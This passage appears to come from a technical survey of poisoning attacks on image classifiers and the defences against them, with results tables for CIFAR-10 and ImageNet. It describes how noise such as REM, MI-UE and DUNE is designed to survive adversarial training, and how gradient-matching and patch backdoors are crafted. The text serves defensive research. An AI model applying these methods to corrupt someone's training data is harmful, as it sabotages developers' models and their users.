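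Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment in other settings, and AT improved on ordinary training in all of them. They used noise made with one network to attack four others, attacked networks that learn from unlabelled images by predicting how far each has been rotated, and tried a two-class subset of ImageNet. The subset had only 100 test images, so each one changes accuracy by a percentage point. They also warn that AT can widen differences in accuracy between groups, which average figures do not show.

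### A stronger version of the same poison

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, developed the idea behind P1 into a more effective attack. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, then ran 250 steps of PGD to push each image towards a fixed wrong class while keeping its correct label. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 7.25% clean accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing.

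It scored below chance because it had learned to associate patterns with the wrong classes. A network trained on dog pictures that contained faint cat patterns classified real cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues took images from an untargeted version of the attack and relabelled each one with the class PGD had pushed it towards, which raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. The poisoned images evidently contained much usable information under the wrong labels, similar to the reversal case of the Gaussian example. Poisons computed from an adversarially trained network, which relies less on fragile features, were much weaker and left a ResNet-18 with 81.79% accuracy.

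AT raised accuracy on the targeted poisons from 7.25% to 83.01%, averaged over five runs. None of the other defences in the comparison came close:

| Training on the poisoned images | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AT | 83.01 |
| Gradient clipping and noise (DPSGD) | 24.61 |
| Blending pairs of images (Mixup) | 15.86 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94 |
| Swapping patches between images (CutMix) | 10.09 |
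| Cutting out patches (Cutout) | 8.11 |
| Random noise | 6.55 |

Fowl and colleagues conclude that even AT does not effectively recover the 94.56% accuracy of a model trained on clean data. Their measurements agree with those of Tao and colleagues, whose conclusion sounds more favourable because it compares AT on poisoned data with AT on clean data rather than with ordinary training on clean data. AT on clean data gave about 85% in the other experiment, so AT itself probably accounts for roughly 9 of the missing 11.5 points and the poison for only 2 or so. The comparison with ordinary training would look much worse on ImageNet, where AT lowers accuracy far more.

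In the same paper, ordinary training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) reached 82.30%, so AT made 50,000 poisoned images about as useful as 5,000 clean ones. When Fowl and colleagues combined the clean tenth with poisoned images for the rest, ordinary training reached 85.34%, which is better than AT on fully poisoned data. With a clean fifth it reached 88.23%. These results come from separate experiments and possibly from different variants of the poison, but they suggest that AT is mainly useful against this type of attack when almost no clean data remain. Tao and colleagues likewise found that adding clean images helped ordinary training on SVHN, the house-number dataset, and they recommend combining clean data with AT.

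### When the budgets do not match

The theorem assumes that the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, but a developer usually does not know the attacker's budget. Tao and colleagues varied the defender's budget against attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Too small a budget failed to stop the attacks, and too large a budget lowered accuracy slightly. The best values were about 0.25 against P1 and P2 and about 0.4 against P3 and P4, and a budget of 0.1 already removed most of the effect of P5. All of these are below 0.5, the minimum the theorem assumes.

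The Gaussian example shows how a smaller budget can be enough. Reversal moves the fragile mean by 0.02, from 0.01 to −0.01, but AT's inner attack only has to move it by 0.01, back to zero, to make the negative weight useless. Accuracy on reversed data is 67% at a budget of 0.005 and 84.1% at 0.01, and doubling the budget to 0.02 does not raise it further. After exaggeration, a budget of 0.03 would eliminate the fragile features and lower accuracy from 92.1% to 84.1%.

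In a more recent test covering more poisons, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four AT budgets against poisons with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy in percent. EM is the noise of Huang and colleagues, AP is the poison of Fowl and colleagues, and the other four poisons come from papers published between 2021 and 2024.

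| Defender's budget | No poison | EM | AP | NTGA | AR | TUE | GUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 23.11 | 17.41 | 11.25 | 12.04 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 52.81 | 22.48 | 87.87 | 92.45 | 91.70 | 17.66 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 84.29 | 88.14 | 88.36 | 89.81 | 89.29 | 71.21 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.42 | 85.48 | 86.27 | 87.09 | 86.07 | 86.54 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 84.57 | 82.70 | 84.22 | 84.54 | 84.10 | 84.37 |

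The bottom row closely matches the 2021 result. AT reached 85.10% on clean data, against 85.18% in the earlier experiment, and 82.70% to 84.57% on these six poisons. It protects less well against newer ones, reaching 70.56% on Zhu and colleagues' own poison and 74.5% on the one in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025). *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also reports that AT brought accuracy back to a similar level for every poison in its comparison, with some loss of accuracy on clean data.

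However, the matched budget of 8/255 was not the best choice for any of the six poisons. Lowering it to 6/255 raised accuracy on all of them, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Lowering it to 4/255 raised accuracy by about 5 points on AP, AR and TUE but reduced it by 13 points on GUE. At 2/255, AR and TUE had almost no effect on the trained network, which kept about 92% accuracy, while AP and GUE reduced accuracy to around 20%.

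Setting the defender's budget too low therefore reduces accuracy far more than setting it too high. In this range, each extra 2/255 in the budget lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.2 to 2.4 points, whereas reducing the budget from 4/255 to 2/255 lowered accuracy on AP by 66 points. A developer who knows only that the attacker's noise is no larger than 8/255 has good reason to choose a budget near 8/255, even though a smaller one would probably give slightly better accuracy.

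### Choosing what AT may change

The defender chooses both the size of the budget and which changes to the image AT may make. Tao and colleagues show how much this second choice matters with a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, in which each picture has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a photograph of a car, and the other pairs a one with a photograph of a truck.

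Networks trained normally on these pictures learn to use the digit and ignore the photograph. They score 99.9% or 100% on ordinary test pictures, but about 49%, no better than guessing, when the digits are random. The digit acts like a poison because it is an easy pattern that predicts the label in training and stops the network from learning about the photograph.

Shah and colleagues, who created the dataset in 2020, had tried AT on it without success. They let every pixel in the picture change by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit's pixels take any value and kept the photograph fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pictures with random digits.

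| Network | Ordinary training | AT, 0.3 everywhere | AT, digit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 90.8 |

The earlier failure probably occurred because a change of 0.3 is too small to turn a white stroke black but large enough to obscure the difference between a car and a truck. AT then made the photograph less reliable than the digit, which encouraged the network to rely even more on the digit. With the other set of changes, the digit was uninformative, so the network had to use the photograph. Its accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell, from nearly 100% to about 90%, because it no longer used the digit there either.

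This experiment supports the theorem's logic, since AT works when the permitted changes cover what the attacker might have done and leave the real content intact. But this defence assumes the developer knows where the misleading pattern is, and a developer who knew that could crop out the digit instead. Small noise spread over the whole image is a favourable case for AT because a small ℓ∞ budget covers the noise without hiding the object.

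Some recent defences still search for the worst case but change the set of permitted alterations. UEraser, for example, makes several distorted or recoloured versions of each image and, early in training, uses the one with the highest loss. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, describe standard AT as only partially effective, because matching the attacker's budget proportionally reduces clean accuracy. In their tests on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, UEraser recovered between 83.88% and 90.21% accuracy, including 88.39% on the poison of Fowl and colleagues, and reached 91.93% on clean data. These figures are mostly higher than AT's at the matched budget.

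UEraser's results vary more between papers, however. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* reports 61.80% for one version of UEraser on the same type of poison and only 79.88% on clean data, which may mean that the network had not trained for long enough. UEraser also lacks the guarantee that the theorem gives AT, because the distorted versions of an image may not include the original or anything with at least as high a loss.

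## Perturbations designed to survive adversarial training

Adversarial training (AT) became the usual remedy for availability attacks after 2021, and attackers began to design noise to withstand it. The theorem behind the defence requires the defender's budget to be large enough, and it sets only an upper limit on the loss on clean images. An attack can therefore succeed if the defender chooses too small a budget, or if the noise keeps the worst-case loss so high that the theorem guarantees very little. The theorem also does not cover changes outside the budget, such as a shift in colour.

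### Anticipating the defender's perturbation

AT counters Huang and colleagues' noise by raising the loss that the noise had brought down. In 2022 Fu, He and colleagues proposed robust error-minimising noise (REM), which allows for the defender's perturbation in advance. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, give its objective, which in the notation used for AT is

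min over θ of E[ min over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of L(θ, x + u + δ, y) ]

Here u is the attacker's noise, ε is its budget, and δ is the perturbation that the attacker expects from a defender with budget κ. The inner maximum simulates AT. The noise has to keep the loss low even after δ is added, so that AT has little loss left to reduce.

This works only if the defender's budget, κ, is smaller than the noise budget, ε. Fu and colleagues allowed 8/255 for the noise and assumed the defender would use 4/255. If the noise raises a pixel value from 100 to 108, AT with a budget of 4 can move it anywhere between 104 and 112, so at least half of the change survives. With a budget of 8, AT can restore the original value.

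Targeted poisoning also benefits when the attacker's budget exceeds the defender's. Zhang, Song and colleagues altered 4% of CIFAR-10 by up to 16/255 and trained a ResNet-18 on it using AT with a budget of 2/255. Witches' Brew, which assumes ordinary training, never changed how the network classified the unmodified target image. Poisons computed from an adversarially trained network succeeded in 62.5% of trials. Longer training made poisoning more successful, with one set of poisons always failing after 40 passes through the data but always succeeding after 80. Since the attacker's budget was eight times the defender's, these results are weak evidence of how AT performs at a matched budget.

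### A comparison across five budgets

In March 2026 Zhu and colleagues tested four poisons on CIFAR-10, using the same AT budgets they used for older poisons. The four are REM, its 2024 successor SEM, the ENTF attack that Wen, Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, and Zhu and colleagues' own MI-UE. Each poison changes pixel values by up to 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Defender's budget | No poison | REM | SEM | ENTF | MI-UE |
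|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.45 | 22.94 | 14.78 | 91.96 | 9.95 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 30.64 | 19.41 | 81.38 | 17.39 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 39.45 | 29.77 | 77.95 | 31.79 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 81.91 | 86.82 | 76.84 | 45.55 |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 85.99 | 85.99 | 75.72 | 70.56 |

REM and SEM still work when the defender trains with a budget of 4/255, half the poison's, but raising the defender's budget to 6/255 recovers 42 points of accuracy against REM and 57 against SEM. REM's limit reflects the decision by Fu and colleagues to design it for a defender budget of 4/255. At 8/255, the only budget tested that meets the theorem's condition, neither poison does any harm.

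Wen and colleagues' method, ENTF (short for entangled features), adds noise that moves an image's features away from the centre of the image's own class, so that the classes overlap. Features are the numbers that a network computes before choosing a class. The noise barely affects ordinary training, presumably because a network trained that way can still use fainter patterns that separate the classes.

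In Zhu and colleagues' results, ENTF has a fairly constant effect across AT budgets, although they describe it as effective only against large ones. Compared with AT on clean images, it lowers accuracy by 10.6 points at 2/255, 11.8 at 4/255, 10.7 at 6/255 and 9.4 at 8/255. A developer facing ENTF would do best to avoid AT, whereas one facing REM needs a large AT budget.

MI-UE is harmful in every row. Compared with AT on clean images, it lowers accuracy by 42 points at 6/255 and still by 14.5 points at 8/255. MI-UE therefore makes the developer's choice of budget more important, because reducing it from 8/255 to 6/255 gains about one to three points on the six poisons that were not designed to survive AT but loses 25 on MI-UE. The comparison stops at 8/255, where accuracy on MI-UE was still rising steeply, so a larger budget might recover more.

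Even at the matched budget, ENTF and MI-UE do not contradict the theorem. A network with 70.56% clean accuracy misclassifies 29.44% of clean images, so the theorem only requires its worst-case error on the poisoned images to be at least 29.44%. That is easy to satisfy, since Mądry and colleagues' network had a worst-case error of 54.2% after training on clean data. The noise makes it harder to minimise the AT objective in a way that helps on clean images, which the theorem does not rule out.

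### How MI-UE works

The "MI" stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Zhu and colleagues estimated it between the features of clean images and the features of their poisoned versions. The estimate was lower for every poison that harmed ordinary training than for random noise, and larger reductions tended to accompany larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

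Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with many dimensions, and harder to optimise. Zhu and colleagues therefore prove an upper limit on it, assuming that the features of each class roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the other terms stay fixed, the limit falls as the spread within each class shrinks. MI-UE adds noise that makes the features of images in the same class point in nearly the same direction, while keeping different classes apart. A network can then label all the poisoned dog images correctly without learning how real dogs vary.

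In a further test, they added a penalty on mutual information to Huang and colleagues' noise. Estimated mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and accuracy after ordinary training from 24.17% to 15.62%. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation is, although the penalty may have changed the noise in other ways too. The accuracies come from ordinary training, so the test does not explain the results under AT. ENTF spreads each class out while MI-UE contracts it, and both lower accuracy at a matched budget, so a small spread within classes cannot be the only way to survive AT.

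### Higher clean accuracy, lower robust accuracy

Tao, Feng and colleagues, who had proposed AT as a defence against poisoning, also found a weakness in it. Their attack in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) targets robust accuracy, which the 2021 theorem does not cover. The added noise exaggerates the fragile features, so AT no longer discourages the network from using them.

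In the earlier example with 10,000 fragile features, an adversarially trained classifier ignores these features if the training data are clean but uses them if the attacker has exaggerated them. Using them raises its clean accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1% but lowers its accuracy under a test-time attack of 0.02 from about 84% to about 49%.

Real networks show the same pattern. Tao and colleagues poisoned four datasets with noise of up to 8/255 and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each with a matched budget. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. All figures below are percentages.

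| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| SVHN | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think that training had gone unusually well. This attack does no harm to someone who wants adversarial training purely as a defence against poisoning, but it matters to developers who also want protection against test-time attacks. Huang and colleagues' noise did not have this effect and left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47.25%.

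Tao and colleagues prove that when AT uses twice the attacker's budget, low training loss again implies low loss under test-time attack. For example, if the noise raised a pixel from 100 to 108, a test-time attack on the clean image could lower that pixel to 92, which is 16 away from its training value. In practice, a budget of 14/255 was enough on CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy to 48.63%, slightly above the robust accuracy without poison, but clean accuracy fell to 80.00%.

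### Making the classes overlap

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2025) presents a method meant to make poisoned data impossible to classify well. It raises the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero whenever some images could belong to more than one class. The method estimates this error from how often images with similar features have different labels, then perturbs the images by at most 8/255 to raise the estimate. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.7% to 24.5%.

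AT on these images reached 74.5% accuracy, which the paper describes as 21.5% lower than training on the originals. The comparison appears to be with ordinary training, which reached 95.12% in the paper, 20.6 points higher. AT with the usual budget of 8/255 loses about 10 points even on clean data, so if the experiment used that budget, the poison would account for only about half of the gap, making it somewhat weaker than MI-UE.

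The word "provably" in the title applies only to the estimated Bayes error of the poisoned images, which the proof shows the procedure cannot lower. Clean accuracy is measured on unmodified images, and a classifier may do better or worse on those. Ordinary training on the poisoned set reached only 28.12% clean accuracy, which an error of 24.5% on the poisoned images cannot by itself explain.

The most important claim is that the Bayes-error noise lowers accuracy even when half the training data is clean. Training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with Huang and colleagues' noise raised this to 92.51%, but adding it with the Bayes-error noise lowered it to 69.68%. If other researchers confirm this, mixing in clean data would no longer be a dependable alternative to AT, though a developer who knew which half was clean could still discard the rest.

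### Colour shifts outside the budget

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest accuracy under AT. Its method, DUNE, makes two changes to each image. The first is ordinary noise of up to 8/255 that makes the image resemble a particular wrong class. The second adds a constant to each colour channel, with the same three constants for every image in a class. DUNE computes both changes using five saved versions of a ResNet-18, to make the poison work on more networks.

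A ResNet-18 trained on these images with AT reached 24.96% accuracy, and the older VGG-19 reached 21.72%. When Wang and colleagues used only the noise, the ResNet-18 trained with AT recovered to 77.50%. With only the colour shift, it reached 28.96%, so DUNE's resistance to AT comes almost entirely from the colour shift.

The theorem does not apply, because no ℓ∞ budget limits the colour shift. Wang and colleagues penalise shifts that push three measures of image similarity past set thresholds. The threshold for peak signal-to-noise ratio would permit a root-mean-square change of about 25 on the 0–255 scale, three times the usual limit. The other two thresholds may be stricter. Other poisons outside the budget also work well against adversarial training in their tests. One that changes a single pixel per image by a large amount held accuracy to 40.28%.

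The size of these effects is uncertain because the AT in this experiment seems weaker than AT at 8/255. SEM held accuracy down to 32.43% here, but in Zhu and colleagues' table it held accuracy down only at budgets up to 4/255 and had no effect at 8/255. DUNE might therefore leave more than 25% accuracy at a fully matched budget.

A constant colour shift is also easy to counter for a developer who suspects it. Wang and colleagues standardised the colour channels of each image separately and then compressed the image, which raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 67.97%. They also combined AT with random colour shifts, which helped less. Standardising the colours before AT seems a more natural test, since AT already works fairly well against the remaining noise, but they did not include it in their comparison of combined defences.

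### Compression and other cheaper defences

Several defences try to remove the noise before training, so that the developer can train normally. In 2023 Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed one of the simplest, which is to save every image as a low-quality JPEG or convert it to greyscale. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of the faint noise.

Zhu and colleagues tested JPEG compression at several quality settings, AVATAR, D-VAE and UEraser. AVATAR uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct each image without the noise. D-VAE does this with a network that compresses and rebuilds the image. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

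| Defence | No poison | EM | NTGA | AR | REM | GUE | TUE | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, 8/255 | 85.10 | 84.57 | 84.22 | 84.54 | 85.99 | 84.37 | 84.10 | 70.56 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 86.57 | 85.67 | 81.59 | 86.68 | 84.60 | 86.46 | 85.88 | 85.26 |
| AVATAR | 89.15 | 86.62 | 85.13 | 88.38 | 86.28 | 86.63 | 88.72 | 86.18 |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 91.42 | 89.21 | 91.11 | 86.38 | 90.58 | 91.49 | 84.86 |
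| UEraser | 93.28 | 91.41 | 93.39 | 93.32 | 69.63 | 85.39 | 92.60 | 67.14 |

JPEG compression does slightly better than AT on four of these poisons, slightly worse on NTGA and REM, and 15 points better on MI-UE. It lowers accuracy on clean data by about 8 points, almost as much as AT, because it removes useful detail as well as the perturbations. AVATAR and D-VAE both beat AT in every column, and D-VAE loses only about a point of accuracy when there is no poison. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MI-UE does not withstand the best of these defences.

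Choosing a JPEG quality setting involves the same kind of compromise as choosing an AT budget. On MI-UE, accuracy was 77.55% at quality 6, 85.26% at quality 20 and 84.99% at quality 30. On clean images, it rose from 86.57% at quality 20 to 88.17% at quality 30, so at quality 30 the noise that survived compression was beginning to cancel the benefit of sharper images.

UEraser has the highest accuracy on NTGA, AR and TUE but falls below 70% on REM and MI-UE. It can also be unstable. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on one poison averaged 56% over three VGG-19 runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

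In October 2026 Dang and colleagues tried to improve on UEraser's fixed set of distortions. They train a network on the poisoned images so that it comes to depend on the noise. An operation that disrupts the noise should then raise this network's loss sharply. They therefore use gradients to search up to 18 image operations, such as shearing and blurring, for combinations that raise the loss the most, with a penalty for changing the picture too much.

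The search beat random choice from the same operations when the same poison was used for searching and testing. A ResNet-18 reached 80.0% instead of 77.29% on Huang and colleagues' noise, and 85.88% instead of 80.28% on NTGA. But combinations found on Huang and colleagues' noise transferred badly to AR, where they reached 22.10% and random choice reached 48.01%. UEraser did better than the learned combinations on all six poisons in the study. A developer who does not know which poison is present therefore has little reason so far to prefer the new method.

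### Whether AT is still worth its cost

Compression takes much less computing time than AT. The developer compresses each image once and then trains normally, with one gradient computation per batch, whereas AT with seven PGD steps needs eight. UEraser's advantage over AT is less clear. Dang and colleagues report that it needs 200 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 30, and early in training it must also evaluate several versions of every image.

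Adversarial training and compression both work less well on larger images. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet with five poisons. URP adds one random pattern per class, like P5 in the 2021 experiments, and LSP adds simple blocks of colour.

| Defence | EM | URP | LSP | REM | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80 | 55.28 | 19.39 | 20.93 | 6.78 |
| AT | 44.02 | 44.05 | 43.33 | 31.65 | 15.00 |
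| JPEG compression | 41.12 | 56.53 | 52.35 | 24.23 | 7.93 |
| UEraser | 53.40 | 53.27 | 49.80 | 51.64 | 49.22 |

UEraser beats adversarial training on all five poisons, by 6 to 34 points. On URP, adversarial training does worse than no defence. However, UEraser reaches 49.22% against DUNE here but only 19.55% against it on CIFAR-10, so its success may not carry over to other data.

AT is no longer the best defence against faint noise for a developer who only wants accuracy on clean images. JPEG compression gives similar accuracy to AT on the older poisons and much higher accuracy on MI-UE, with about an eighth of the computation per batch. D-VAE is more accurate still on most of these poisons, but it requires a second network. AT is still worth the extra computation when the developer also needs resistance to test-time attacks, which compression has not been shown to provide in these experiments.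 AT is also the only defence here supported by a theorem, although MI-UE shows that the theorem may guarantee little in practice.

No single defence in these tests handles both MI-UE and DUNE well on CIFAR-10, but a developer need not choose one in advance. In their survey of ways to protect images, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that owners cannot revise their noise after release, and that claims of protection most often fail against opponents who adapt. With a few hundred trustworthy labelled images, a developer could test compression, colour standardisation and D-VAE in turn, and use AT only if they all failed.

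## Training against simulated poisons

Unlike availability attacks, targeted poisoning and backdoors don't lower clean accuracy enough to alert the developer, who therefore has to defend every model, poisoned or not. This makes the accuracy lost to the defence matter more. Geiping and colleagues designed a version of AT to reduce that loss. Most of the changes that ordinary AT prepares a network for are of no use to a poisoner. Their method, called poison immunity, instead runs a small poisoning attack inside every training step and trains the network to withstand it.

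### One training step

The simulated attack is usually gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew. If the attacker again wants the network to classify an aeroplane as a frog, the method is to alter real pictures of frogs until they affect the weights in much the same way as the aeroplane would with the label "frog". In symbols, the attacker looks for small changes δ to the frogs that minimise

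1 − cos( ∇L(θ, aeroplane, "frog"), ∇L(θ, frogs + δ, "frog") )

where both gradients are taken over the weights and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point the same way.

In an example network with only two weights, the loss for classifying an aeroplane as a frog has the gradient (3, 4), and the loss on an unaltered frog image has the gradient (4, −3). The gradients are at right angles, so a small training step on the frog leaves the aeroplane's classification almost unchanged. If the attacker alters the frog image so that its gradient becomes (4, 2), a training step on it with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss for classifying the aeroplane as a frog by about 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 2) = 0.2.

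Poison immunity uses this attack as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and put each one in the poison group with probability s. The rest stand in for the attacker's target. With s = 0.75, about 96 images become poisons and 32 become targets.
2. Choose one wrong label for the targets, namely the commonest class in the poison group. If each target had its own random label, their gradients would largely cancel out.
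3. Perturb the poison group for five steps, within a budget ε, so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Drop the wrong label and update the network on both groups with their original labels.

In the last step, training on the targets with their true labels counteracts the poisons' effect on the weights. The defender does not know the real target, so the method draws new targets from every batch and relies on the resistance carrying over to the real one.

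The defender also has an advantage over the attacker in making poisons. The gradients used to make them depend on the network's current weights, which change throughout training. A real attacker has to finish the altered images before training starts, using a substitute network, and the images may not work on the victim's network. The defender computes each simulated poison on the network that is about to learn from it. Geiping and colleagues therefore used only five steps to make the simulated poisons, compared with 240 for the real attacks in their experiments.

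### Retraining only the last layer

In their most detailed comparison, the victim takes a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrains only its last layer on poisoned data. The attack is Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target image with poisons in the network's feature space. It alters 500 training images, 1% of the total, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
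|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 | 8 |
| Random noise | 90 | 90.45 | 9 |
| Private training, noise 0.0001 | 100 | 92.72 | 8 |
| Private training, noise 0.001 | 100 | 91.26 | 8 |
| Private training, noise 0.01 | 85 | 69.78 | 8 |
| AT, ε = 8/255 | 5 | 77.80 | 42 |
| AT, ε = 16/255 | 5 | 58.98 | 43 |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.25 | 90 | 91.24 | 31 |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.5 | 70 | 89.83 | 35 |
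| Poison immunity, s = 0.75 | 10 | 88.64 | 40 |
| Deep k-NN filter | 75 | 91.94 | 209 |
| Activation clustering filter | 0 | 91.34 | 7 |
| Spectral signatures filter | 0 | 92.09 | 9 |

Ordinary adversarial training stops the attack in 19 of 20 trials but loses 14 points of clean accuracy at the smaller budget and 33 at the larger. Poison immunity at its strongest setting stops it in 18 of 20 and loses 3.3 points. A one-trial difference is too small to rank the two on protection, but poison immunity clearly keeps more accuracy. Poison immunity takes about as long as adversarial training because both generate perturbations for every batch.

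The weaker settings improve clean accuracy only slightly and lose most of the protection. Lowering s from 0.75 to 0.5 raises clean accuracy by 1.2 points and attack success from 10% to 70%.

Differentially private training clips the gradients and adds noise to them, which limits how much any one image can influence the weights. This should help against poisoning in general, but here the noise ruins accuracy at levels too low to stop the attack.

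Much of the protection comes from the layers that the victim does not retrain. When Geiping and colleagues trained the original network with poison immunity and then retrained the last layer normally, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials, with 88.66% clean accuracy. A company that publishes networks for others to adapt could therefore give them most of the protection.

### Other attacks, and attackers who know the defence

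A developer will not know which attack to simulate, so Geiping and colleagues compared simulating the real attack with always simulating gradient matching, at s = 0.75. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Real attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90.0 | 0 | 0 |
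| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing network | 80.0 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer | 55.6 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

Gradient matching is a good general-purpose substitute for the real attack in training, and it did better than simulating the real attack in all three last-layer experiments. Against Bullseye Polytope it also left clean accuracy at 90.34%, so the 88.64% in the earlier comparison understates the clean accuracy the method can reach. The last row shows the backdoor attack that makes faint changes to the training data and uses a visible patch only at test time. Protection was weaker against Convex Polytope, a forerunner of Bullseye Polytope tested in a different set-up, where attack success fell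 from 90% to 40% with a standard error of 16 points.

Training a whole network this way to defend against gradient matching reduced clean accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and increased training time from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes.

Almost any change to the training procedure can defeat an attacker who does not expect it, because the poisons were made for a different network. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. Geiping and colleagues found that the most effective one trained the substitute network with the same defence and settings, then crafted poisons on that network. Applying the defence's perturbations while crafting the poisons weakened the attack, because they obscured the gradients the attacker needed. The results above use adaptive attacks where possible, but the MetaPoison images were ready-made and predate the defence.

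They also plotted the networks' features. In an undefended network, the Bullseye poisons gathered around the target and pulled it into their class. In the defended network, the poisons did not gather there, and the network treated the few near the target much like mislabelled pictures, giving them the target's class instead of the one on their labels.

The method still made gradient matching less successful when the attacker poisoned up to 10% of CIFAR-10, which is every image in one class, although the attack succeeded more often as the number of poisons grew. An attacker who can alter 5,000 images to change how one image is classified is not very realistic, but the experiment shows that the protection does not depend on poisons being rare.

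### Pasting patches instead of searching for them

A visible trigger needs a different simulation because it does not resemble the faint noise used in ordinary AT or gradient matching. Geiping and colleagues pasted a 4×4-pixel patch, either a random checkerboard or a small Firefox logo, into the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's class. They simulated the attack in several ways, from sampling random patches to optimising each patch for maximum effect. The image-patch version copies a 16×16 square from another image in the batch and adjusts the label to match the mixture.

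| Defence | Checkerboard success (%) | Logo success (%) | Clean accuracy, logo data (%) | Time, logo data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.7 | 91.67 | 17 min |
| Spectral signatures | 68.6 | 83.9 | 77.42 | 23 min |
| Activation clustering | 79.7 | 86.8 | 80.43 | 29 min |
| Private training | 50.2 | 94.4 | 69.24 | 18 min |
| Random noise patches | 29.8 | 66.1 | 91.88 | 20 min |
| Large noise patches | 33.9 | 54.5 | 89.02 | 19 min |
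| Optimised patches | 62.7 | 79.9 | 92.01 | 6 h 1 min |
| Patches from other images | 25.8 | 25.6 | 91.15 | 17 min |

The optimised patches, the closest equivalent to AT's search for the worst case, took six hours and did not protect against the logo trigger. Geiping and colleagues suggest that their optimisation target may have been poor, or that the search should also have covered the patch's shape and position. Patches from other images took no extra time and cut the attack's success rate to about 26% for both triggers, while noise patches protected mainly against noise.

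The version that performed best is identical to CutMix, which involves no adversary. This weakens the case for adversarial training here, because a well-chosen random change did better than a worst-case one. CutMix failed against the availability poison of Fowl and colleagues, though, so it is not a general remedy. A backdoor that works on a quarter of triggered images may also still be useful to an attacker.

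### The case for filtering

In the last-layer comparison, two filters beat poison immunity on every measure. Activation clustering splits image features into two clusters and discards the suspicious one, while spectral signatures discards images that stand out along the main direction in which the features vary. Both reached 0% attack success with at least 91.3% clean accuracy in under ten minutes.

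Geiping and colleagues reply that this setting suits filters. Bullseye Polytope packs 500 poisons around one point in feature space, where they are easy to find, and retraining only the last layer limits what a training-based defence can change. They had also given the spectral signatures filter the number of poisons. When the victim trained a whole network and the attacker used gradient matching, filters protected much less well than poison immunity. The patch experiment also supports their argument, since both filters failed there and reduced accuracy by 10 to 15 points.

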